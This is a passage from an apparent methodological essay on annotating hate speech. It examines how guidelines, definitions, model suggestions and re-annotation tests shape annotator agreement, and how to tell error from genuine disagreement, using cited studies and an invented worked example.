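If guidelines lead annotators to make the same mistakes without making each annotator more accurate, the annotators will agree more, but a majority vote will correct fewer of their mistakes. The final labels will then be less accurate than before, even though kappa and alpha will both be higher.

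A mistaken rule in a guideline can produce shared errors in the same way, but people can read the rule. A model's suggested label usually comes without a reason, so people would have to infer the model's standard from many examples.

### Two teams with different definitions

As Hou's experiment suggested, two teams can each agree internally while labelling different things. In an example from Korre and colleagues, someone uses a homophobic slur to insult collectivists. One definition of hate speech covers sexual orientation and political opinion, while another covers neither. A team using the first definition should label the post hateful and a team using the second should not, so the two teams could disagree even if each was unanimous.

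Their collection shows how widely definitions vary. It draws on laws, platform policies, research papers, dictionaries and Wikipedia, and covers more than 100 cultures. Researchers often borrow a definition written for another purpose. A dataset in Levantine Arabic, for example, uses one from an encyclopedia of the American constitution. That definition protects people on grounds that include gender, religion and sexual orientation, whereas the Syrian law in the collection mentions only race. Labels based on the encyclopedia's definition could be entirely consistent and still be a poor guide to what is illegal in Syria.

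Korre and colleagues tested how different definitions of hate speech affect language models. They had Llama 3 label the same 500 Gab posts with one definition at a time, using a setting meant to prevent random variation in its answers. The model called 171 posts hateful with the dataset's own definition and 219 with a more detailed one from the Macedonian Wikipedia. Its answers differed on 54 posts, about 11%, many of which attacked people for their politics or for being undocumented migrants.

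This evidence comes from models, which may not apply definitions the way people do. The researchers concluded that the models relied partly on what they had already learned about hate speech.

Combining datasets labelled under different definitions would bring back the inconsistency that guidelines had removed, even if each dataset had a high kappa. Anyone combining datasets therefore needs to compare their definitions as well as their agreement scores.

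### When moving the labels is the purpose

Supporters of prescriptive annotation can reply that guidelines are supposed to change the labels. In Ross and colleagues' survey, people who saw Twitter's rule were more willing to ban tweets, which on this view is not a flaw in the rule. Similarly, a platform that wants to permit reclaimed slurs should welcome the change that Sap and colleagues produced.

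The reply is convincing when the policy describes what the system should do and annotators apply it even if they disagree with it. It is much less convincing when the rule is a shortcut. The platform in the invented example adopted the slur list to find attacks on protected groups, so it can't defend the list by pointing out that annotators followed it. The reply also fails if annotators agree because of something outside the policy, such as a pattern in the examples or a model's suggestions, since these influences don't necessarily move labels towards the policy.

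Whether labels are valid also depends on their purpose, so the same guidelines can make them better for enforcing a policy but worse for studying harm. If a researcher used the platform's labels to estimate how much harmful content its users see, the estimate would be wrong even if the platform had applied its policy perfectly, because the count would include reclaimed slurs and omit threats.

### Separating valid agreement from forced agreement

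A project could ask annotators what label the policy requires for each post and whether they personally consider the post hateful. The table below suggests how to interpret the answers.

| Policy labels | Personal views | Likely explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Annotators agree | Most match the policy label | The policy and the annotators' judgment coincide |
| Annotators agree | Most contradict the policy label | Annotators are applying a rule they think gives the wrong result |
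| Annotators agree | Views are divided | The policy settles a contested question |
| Annotators disagree | Annotators agree | The policy is unclear, or annotators find it hard to apply |

For the slur rule, the second row would contain most of the reclaimed slurs and slur-free threats, and the platform could decide whether it wants those results. With the policy labels alone, it would see only near-perfect agreement.

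People seem able to separate their own reaction from another standard. In the control condition of Sap and colleagues' experiment, annotators said that 42.5% of tweets in African American English could offend somebody, but only 26.9% offended them personally. However, telling annotators the likely race of a tweet's author changed both answers, so instructions can influence personal views too. It would be safer to collect those views before annotators read the guidelines, or from a separate group. If the aim is to measure harm to a particular community, that group should include its members.

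Personal views can't show whether annotators have understood the policy, but the people who wrote it could check by labelling a sample of posts without seeing the annotators' answers. The sample should include posts for which the policy and a likely shortcut give different results, such as threats without slurs. *Harm Is Behavioural, Moderation Is Lexical* (2026) cites a related 2018 proposal to use artificial test sets to measure whether programs treat words for social groups as signs of toxicity.

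A project could also keep the policy the same and vary the examples or model suggestions that annotators see. For instance, some annotators could get examples with slurs and others examples without. If the labels change too, part of the agreement within each group comes from the examples or suggestions and not from the policy. Schroeder and colleagues collected suitable data for this test, because one group saw suggestions from GPT-4 and another saw suggestions from Llama for the same quotes. If people mostly copied the suggestions, the two groups' labels should differ wherever the models' suggestions did. If the suggestions mainly helped people notice themes that were really there, the labels should be more alike than the suggestions were.

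## What the remaining disagreement consists of

Some disagreement remains after annotators receive guidelines and training. Supporters of strict guidelines tend to treat it as error, while perspectivists tend to treat it as information. A third position is that researchers should find out what caused a disagreement before deciding whether to keep it. Kraus and Kroll (2025) defend a version of this view in *Maximizing Signal in Human-Model Preference Alignment*. They call disagreement "noise" if it comes from mistakes, lapses of attention or unclear instructions, and "signal" if annotators differ because the task requires them to draw on their own beliefs and experience.

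Sorting disagreements by cause is useful mainly because different causes need different remedies. A majority vote can outweigh one annotator's slip, but it can't supply missing context, such as the conversation a post was replying to. Rewriting a rule helps if annotators interpret it differently, but not if one of them clicked the wrong button. Keeping every label preserves mistakes along with minority views. People who want labels to follow a single policy and people who want them to record a range of opinions both need to know which labels are mistakes.

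Kraus and Kroll sort disagreements mainly by type of task, using a scale from Potter and Levine-Donnerstein (1999). The scale starts with manifest content, such as the number of words in a document, where disagreement means that somebody miscounted. Next comes "latent pattern" content, which annotators infer from cues. Sang and Stanton (2021), in *The Origin and Value of Disagreement Among Data Labelers*, give the example of a sign of sarcasm that reverses a statement's apparent meaning. The scale ends with "latent projective" content, which annotators can judge only by drawing on their own beliefs and experience. Kraus and Kroll put sexist language in this category and would keep disagreements about it.

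They also advise against defining projective content exhaustively. They retell a story about UCLA researchers who focused on getting high agreement when classifying violence in television programmes. The researchers achieved it, but their scheme put *America's Funniest Home Videos* in the same category of violence as the crime series *Walker, Texas Ranger*. This is a good reason to avoid long definitions in descriptive annotation, but not when annotators have to apply a platform's policy.

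However, the type of task is too broad a category to explain why annotators disagree. Judging sexist language is projective if annotators give their own view, but closer to recognising a pattern if they apply a written rule. Disagreements within a single task can also have many causes. Kraus and Kroll accept that subjective tasks contain noise, and they recommend a pilot study to examine it. The study should check whether disagreements come from errors in the task design, mistakes or ambiguities in the instructions, or personal judgments that no clarification would settle.

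Their case study shows how hard that can be. They asked 80 people whether 50 questions for a language model required an answer based on opinion or values. Participants chose "yes", "maybe" or "no", and alpha was only 0.21. The researchers had removed some of the noise by giving everyone a practice question and excluding six other people who failed an attention check. But their definition of a subjective answer included "any assertions over which reasonable people would disagree", and participants with the same values could have interpreted that phrase differently.

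### Why surviving guidance proves little

Annotators who still disagree after reading detailed rules may have different values, but they may also have made mistakes, found a gap in the rules or lacked context. In Korre and colleagues' study, for example, legal experts had the full text of each law and still disagreed about whether they could consider the political background of a tweet.

As guidelines settle more of the disagreements about standards, slips account for a larger share of the disagreements that remain. Suppose that two annotators disagree on 26 posts out of 100, on 20 because they use different standards and on 6 because one of them slipped. If guidelines settle 18 of the disagreements about standards, the share caused by slips rises from 6 of 26 to 6 of 8.

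In Röttger and colleagues' experiment, pairs of annotators with detailed guidelines disagreed about 6% of the time. If all the annotators held the same view of every post but each independently mislabelled 3% of posts by mistake, pairs would also disagree about 6% of the time. Mistakes could therefore explain the figure without any difference of values, though this doesn't show that they were the cause.

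The remaining disagreement can come from annotators' values as well as from error. A rule against "degrading" language, for example, still leaves annotators to decide what degrades someone. Researchers need evidence to tell whether values or error explain a particular disagreement, and several tests can provide some.

### Asking the same person again

Researchers can check for careless slips by asking annotators to label the same posts again, since a slip is unlikely to recur on the same post. In *Temporal and Second Language Influence on Intra-Annotator Agreement and Stability*, Abercrombie, Hovy and Prabhakaran (2023) recruited 30 crowdworkers who were native German speakers fluent in English. The crowdworkers labelled 96 texts, half in each language, as hateful or not hateful, then labelled them again two to eight weeks later. Half of the texts appeared in the other language the second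 time. The results cover the 22 people who completed both rounds and answered every check question correctly.

On average, annotators gave a text the same label both times in 74.5% of cases, a kappa of 0.49. Changing the language didn't make them less consistent. Individual consistency ranged from 20.0% to 91.6%. Someone who tossed a coin would match about half of their earlier labels, so carelessness alone can't easily explain the 20.0%. That annotator may have adopted a very different standard in the second round.

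These results can be used to estimate how much disagreement comes from lasting differences between annotators. Two annotators gave the same text different labels 35.8% of the time, and one annotator gave the same text different labels on two occasions 25.5% of the time. Without lasting differences between annotators, the two figures should be about the same, so those differences could explain the gap of roughly 10 percentage points. The other 25 points, about 70% of the disagreement, are no more than one would expect from the inconsistency of individual annotators.

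This division is only rough, because some annotators may have remembered their earlier answers, which would make them look more consistent, and others may have sincerely changed their minds. The division also doesn't describe disagreement under detailed guidelines, because Abercrombie and colleagues deliberately gave annotators only a one-sentence definition and two examples. They mention a similar project on abusive language, by Cercas Curry and colleagues (2021), in which closely supervised experts had a kappa of 0.89 with their own earlier labels.

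Asking annotators to label the same texts again can also help to sort individual texts. If annotators disagree with each other but repeat their own labels, Abercrombie and colleagues consider the text subjective. If they also change their own labels, the text is probably ambiguous or difficult. Agreement between annotators and each annotator's agreement with their own earlier labels had a correlation of 0.62 across texts, so many of the texts that divided annotators also received inconsistent labels from the same person.

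However, annotators can also be consistent because they repeat the same mistake. The annotator in Goldzycher and colleagues' project who kept misapplying the rule on protected groups would probably have made many of the same mistakes two weeks later. A repetition test would have made those labels look like a firm minority opinion.

### Adding context or discussing the post

Chen and Zhang (2023), in *Judgment Sieve*, try to distinguish unclear comments from comments that divide annotators, using a single round of labelling. Annotators mark the range of toxicity scores they would accept for each comment, instead of giving one score. A wide range means the annotator is unsure, and the average width of the ranges is the comment's ambiguity score. If annotators mark narrow ranges in different places, each is sure but they disagree.

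Wide ranges are more likely to overlap by chance, so the disagreement score has to allow for their width. On a scale from 0 to 1, the calculation for two annotators is:

agreement of A with B = (length shared by both ranges / length of A's range) − length of B's range

The last term is the overlap expected by chance. Chen and Zhang average agreement over all annotators and reverse the sign to get disagreement, so a negative score means the ranges overlap more than chance would predict. The table applies the calculation to three invented comments.

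| Ranges marked by two annotators | Ambiguity | Disagreement | What would probably help |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.10–0.30 and 0.60–0.80 | 0.20 | 0.20 | Discussion and a clearer rule |
| 0.10–0.80 and 0.20–0.90 | 0.70 | −0.16 | More context |
| 0.20–0.40 and 0.25–0.45 | 0.20 | −0.55 | Nothing |

A highly ambiguous comment gets more context, such as the message it replied to. If disagreement is high, a small group discusses the comment and proposes a general guideline that would prevent similar disputes. Later annotators see that guideline.

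Chen and Zhang tested added context and new guidelines on 50 comments from Wikipedia's discussion pages. Context reduced ambiguity by 25.7% in the most ambiguous tenth of comments, and the guidelines reduced disagreement by 11.2% in the most disputed tenth. But adding context to every comment increased average disagreement by 3.54%. Ljubešić and colleagues' "deep state" example shows how this can happen.

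The evidence for the remedies is limited because a tenth of 50 comments is only five. Comments chosen for extreme scores also tend to get less extreme scores when judged again, so some of the improvement might have occurred without the remedies. In a simulation, matching the remedy to the cause reduced both ambiguity and disagreement on the most uncertain comments, whereas applying the same remedy to everything reduced one and increased the other. The advantage of matching was not statistically significant when the researchers included comments that needed no remedy.

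The ranges can also mislead, because an annotator who confidently misunderstands a comment will mark a narrow range, and the result will look like disagreement when the problem is missing context. Nobody would notice the problem if every annotator misunderstood the comment in the same way, as both annotators did when they saw the bomb comment without its video.

Schaekermann, Goh and colleagues (2018), in *Resolvable vs. Irresolvable Disagreement*, examined which disputes people can settle by discussion. Crowdworkers decided whether product reviews were sarcastic, or whether a sentence said that someone had lived or died in a particular place, so the results apply to toxicity only by analogy. The workers first labelled the texts alone, then discussed each dispute twice in an online chat, in groups of three with one dissenter. Finally, each member privately chose a label or "irresolvable".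 A dispute counted as resolved only if everyone chose the same label.

The analysis covered 308 groups, a third of which had shrunk to two people with opposing views. Disputes were harder to resolve when members blamed a fuzzy definition, contradictory evidence in the text, or the subjectivity of the case. A group with an even chance of resolving a dispute when nobody mentions any of these causes has an estimated chance of about 10% when everyone calls the case subjective, and about 19% when everyone blames a fuzzy definition. Contradictory evidence has almost the same effect as a fuzzy definition.

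The result for fuzzy definitions shows that an unresolved dispute isn't necessarily a conflict of values. Only the people running the project could rewrite the definition, so the crowdworkers couldn't fix it themselves. The crowdworkers also named the causes after the discussion, so some may have blamed the definition because they had failed to agree.

A resolved dispute also doesn't prove that people have come to share a view. Groups were more likely to reach agreement if one member wrote much more than another, perhaps because that person had better arguments or because the others gave in. The researchers also offered a bonus whenever everyone in a group chose the correct answer, which gave members a reason to converge. Chen and Zhang reduce this problem by testing the written guideline that a discussion produces. If it helps people who label posts alone, pressure to agree with the group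 can't explain the improvement.

### Patterns between groups

Disagreement can follow annotators' politics and attitudes, which random slips shouldn't do. In *How Crowd Worker Factors Influence Subjective Annotations*, Hettiachchi, Holcombe-James and colleagues asked 109 crowdworkers to look for sexist and misogynistic hate speech in tweets directed at authors, journalists and activists. The workers also completed questionnaires about their morals, personality and attitudes to women. Their political leaning, moral integrity, personality traits and sexist attitudes significantly affected how often they agreed with experts and how many tweets they labelled as hate speech.

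This shows that some of the disagreement was systematic, but not why. Annotators' attitudes may have affected their opinion of a tweet, or how they applied a rule they all understood. If their job was to apply the rule, the second effect would be an error, even if it was systematic.

The instructions make the political differences in the labels harder to interpret, because they might have invited some of them. Four of the five categories of hate speech had definitions, such as speech that treats women as objects for men's sexual use. The fifth asked for the annotator's personal view. It was for content "that you think ought to be tagged as hate speech" but that didn't fit the others. The experts had put 20 of the 50 hateful tweets in this category.

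Hettiachchi and colleagues also cite an experiment by Hube and colleagues (2019), in which workers labelled statements about controversial topics as neutral or opinionated. Workers with strong opinions gave biased labels, and labels became more consistent when workers had to predict what most others would choose. The workers' opinions presumably hadn't changed, so the size of a group difference can depend on the question workers are asked.

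Another problem is that group averages don't predict individual judgments well. Suppose 60% of one group and 45% of another call a post hateful, and the groups are the same size. Guessing that each annotator holds their group's majority view would be right 57.5% of the time, compared with 52.5% for guessing "hateful" every time. Knowing an annotator's group therefore improves accuracy by only 5 percentage points, even though the groups differ by 15.

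Salminen and colleagues (2018) collected toxicity ratings from crowdworkers in 50 countries. According to Hettiachchi and colleagues, they found significant differences between countries but larger ones between individuals. Wojatzki and colleagues (2018) asked 40 men and 40 women to judge 400 German statements about women. Men and women judged hate speech consistently, particularly when the misogyny was extreme.

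Group patterns can show that a majority vote discards some groups' labels more often than others', but not whether a particular annotator's dissent is a considered view. A lack of group differences doesn't prove that the dissent is a mistake, either.

### Asking annotators why they differed

A more direct method is to show annotators each other's answers and ask them to explain the differences. Schouten, Markov and Vossen (2026) did this in *ToxiREX* for part of a dataset of Reddit comments in six languages. Three annotators read each comment in its conversation. If they thought it had a toxic implication, they wrote the main one down and answered questions about it, such as whom it concerned and whether it referred to the past, present or future.

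Agreement was low, with Fleiss' kappa averaging 0.42 across the languages for whether a comment might be toxic and 0.24 for whether the implication concerned a situation, a quality or a behaviour. Schouten and colleagues suspected that there was less real disagreement than this, because annotators could have had different implications in mind.

They tested this on 47 English comments. The annotators corrected their own errors and then sorted the remaining differences into three main groups:

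- compatible answers, where the annotators accepted that the others were also correct;
- subjective differences, where they preferred their own answer but thought that the others rested on a valid reading;
- fundamental disagreements with another annotator's interpretation.

They set aside differences that followed from an earlier answer. For example, two annotators who chose different targets will naturally give different answers about what kind of group the target is.

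All three annotators originally gave the same answer for 34% to 82% of comments, depending on the question. After they corrected errors and counted compatible answers as agreement, the figure was at least 72% for every question. Most of the remaining differences were subjective.

The causes of disagreement varied by question. Asked when the implied event took place, annotators gave the same answer on 34% of comments and different but compatible answers on another 34%. Asked whether the implication was positive, neutral or negative, they differed only because of errors on 21% of comments. A project that handled disagreement the same way on both questions would either discard many correct answers about time or keep many wrong ones about tone.

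One comment discussed the idea that an earthquake was God's punishment for President Erdoğan's turn away from secularism. One annotator recorded harm to Muslim Turks, and the other two recorded bad behaviour by Erdoğan or his government. The comment implies both, so the annotators differed only because the task asked for one main implication. Allowing several implications would probably have removed the disagreement without changing the definitions.

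Agreement was much lower on the whole implied statement, because a difference on any one question makes the whole statement different. All three annotators gave identical statements for only 4% of comments. The share rose to 43% after errors were corrected and compatible answers were counted as agreement.

According to Schouten and colleagues, even the differences that annotators called subjective were usually about what a comment meant. One comment accused supporters of Israel of lying and stealing land, and the annotators disagreed about whether it targeted only Israel or also its supporters. They could disagree about this even if they held the same views on Israel and hate speech.

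The study can't show how often disagreements about toxicity are errors. The researchers analysed only comments that the annotators had already agreed contained a toxic implication. This excluded every dispute over whether a comment was toxic at all, which are the disputes that matter most for moderation. The annotators also judged their own disagreements, and may have been readier to call a colleague's answer valid than wrong. To check for this, an outside reviewer could sort some of the same cases without knowing who gave which answer.

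Annotators can also break their judgment into parts as they label. Sang and Stanton developed 39 statements about a post, such as "This post encourages violence" and "This post probably distorts the facts". If two annotators give a post different overall labels, their answers could show whether they disagree about its content, target or likely effect. Sang and Stanton tested the statements with 170 annotators but on only one hateful and one neutral example, so the results can't show how well the method would work on borderline posts.

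### Checking the rules themselves

Asking people to explain each disagreement takes a lot of time. Rair, Goupil and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Black-Box Labels*, instead look for rules that produce disagreement across many texts. They tested their method on commercial documents, mostly in French, not on hate speech. Each sentence was supposed to belong to one of four categories: performance and efficiency, user experience and brand value, obligation and safety, or no persuasive value. Experts had written three yes-or-no criteria for each of the three persuasive categories.

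Five language models checked 4,699 sentences against all nine criteria. Rair and colleagues looked for two faults. They examined a criterion only on sentences where at least one model had marked it as applying, to exclude easy agreement about irrelevant sentences.

An unstable criterion often divides the models almost evenly. For "mandatory requirement", the models split three to two in 38.2% of cases and all said "yes" in 20.1%. For "perceived quality", they split three to two in 23.3% and all said "yes" in 44.9%. Rair and colleagues suggest that words such as "premium" make quality easier to recognise, while "mandatory" could mean required by law, by a contract or in practice. Specifying which meaning applies would remedy this ambiguity.

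Overlapping categories cause disagreement even when each criterion is clear. Among sentences that met at least one criterion, 44.6% met criteria from more than one category. For example, the sentence "This runs 10× faster and feels intuitive" is about both performance and user experience. Annotators who agree that it is about both can still choose different labels, because they are allowed only one and have no rule for choosing it. The project needs a rule about which category takes priority, or permission to choose both, because better definitions wouldn't help.

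The 44.6% is probably a high estimate, because a criterion counted if even one model answered "yes". But Rair and colleagues report that the main patterns persisted under stricter thresholds. They also had five human experts label 389 different sentences. The experts were most often divided between performance and user experience, on 37.5% of the sentences that met any criterion, compared with about 15% to 17% for the other two pairs of categories. The models' criteria also overlapped most between performance and user experience.

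The same audit could be useful for hate speech guidelines, but it would need to be tested there. Suppose annotators must label each post as either a threat or a demand for exclusion. "Leave this street or we'll burn your house down" is both. Annotators who agree about what such posts contain could still choose different labels, and the resulting low kappa would look like a dispute about hate speech.

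Rair and colleagues acknowledge that the audit can't show whether an unstable criterion is badly written or touches on a real difference of opinion. It also can't detect a bad rule that everyone applies the same way. Language models may share assumptions that people don't, so researchers would need to check the results with human annotators.

### Following one post to a decision

An invented example shows how the tests can be used together. Six annotators are labelling this reply for a social media platform: "Send the whole lot back. They've had their chance." The guidelines list asylum seekers as a protected group. One rule classes demands to exclude a protected group as hateful, and another permits criticism of immigration policy. All six annotators gave their personal view of the reply before reading the guidelines, then labelled it under the policy. A, B and C chose "hateful", and D,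 E and F chose "not hateful".

Two weeks later, the researchers ask everyone to label the post again and then explain their answer. A, B and C keep their labels and cite the rule on exclusion.

| Annotator | Second label | Explanation | What the researchers should do |
|---|---|---|---|
| D | Hateful | D read the post too quickly the first time | Correct the label |
| E | Not hateful | E thought "the whole lot" meant a football team's new players | Show annotators the article that the post was replying to |
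| F | Not hateful | F applied the rule that permits criticism of policy | Revise the rules |

Repeating the annotation revealed D's slip but did not distinguish E from F. Both were consistent, though E had misunderstood the post and F had found two conflicting rules. A group discussion might have hidden that conflict, because F could have given in to the majority before anyone noticed it.

The article is about asylum seekers in a hotel, and E changes the label after seeing it. A, B and C should see it too, since they may have only guessed the target correctly. The policy's writers then decide that a demand to remove every member of a protected group counts as exclusion, even in a debate about immigration. They add this to the guidelines and ask new annotators to label similar posts, to check that the wording works for people who didn't take part in the dispute.

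If F still chooses "not hateful", the researchers should check how F labeled other posts that demand excluding people. F may be misreading the revised rule in all of them, in which case F needs more training and the earlier labels need correcting. The policy's writers should also label the post independently. If they disagree with each other, the problem is that the platform hasn't decided what its policy is, rather than F's labeling.

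No project has the resources to do this for every disputed post. Researchers could instead examine a random sample of disputes, estimate how common each cause is, and begin with remedies that apply to many posts at once, such as stating what annotators should do when two rules conflict or showing them the parent comment.

None of this requires the annotators to share an opinion. Suppose four of them personally found the post hateful and two did not. The platform needs one policy label to train its moderation program, but a researcher who studies public opinion should keep the personal answers from both groups. Those answers also need checking. E's original opinion was about footballers, so E would have to read the article and then say again whether they personally find the post hateful.
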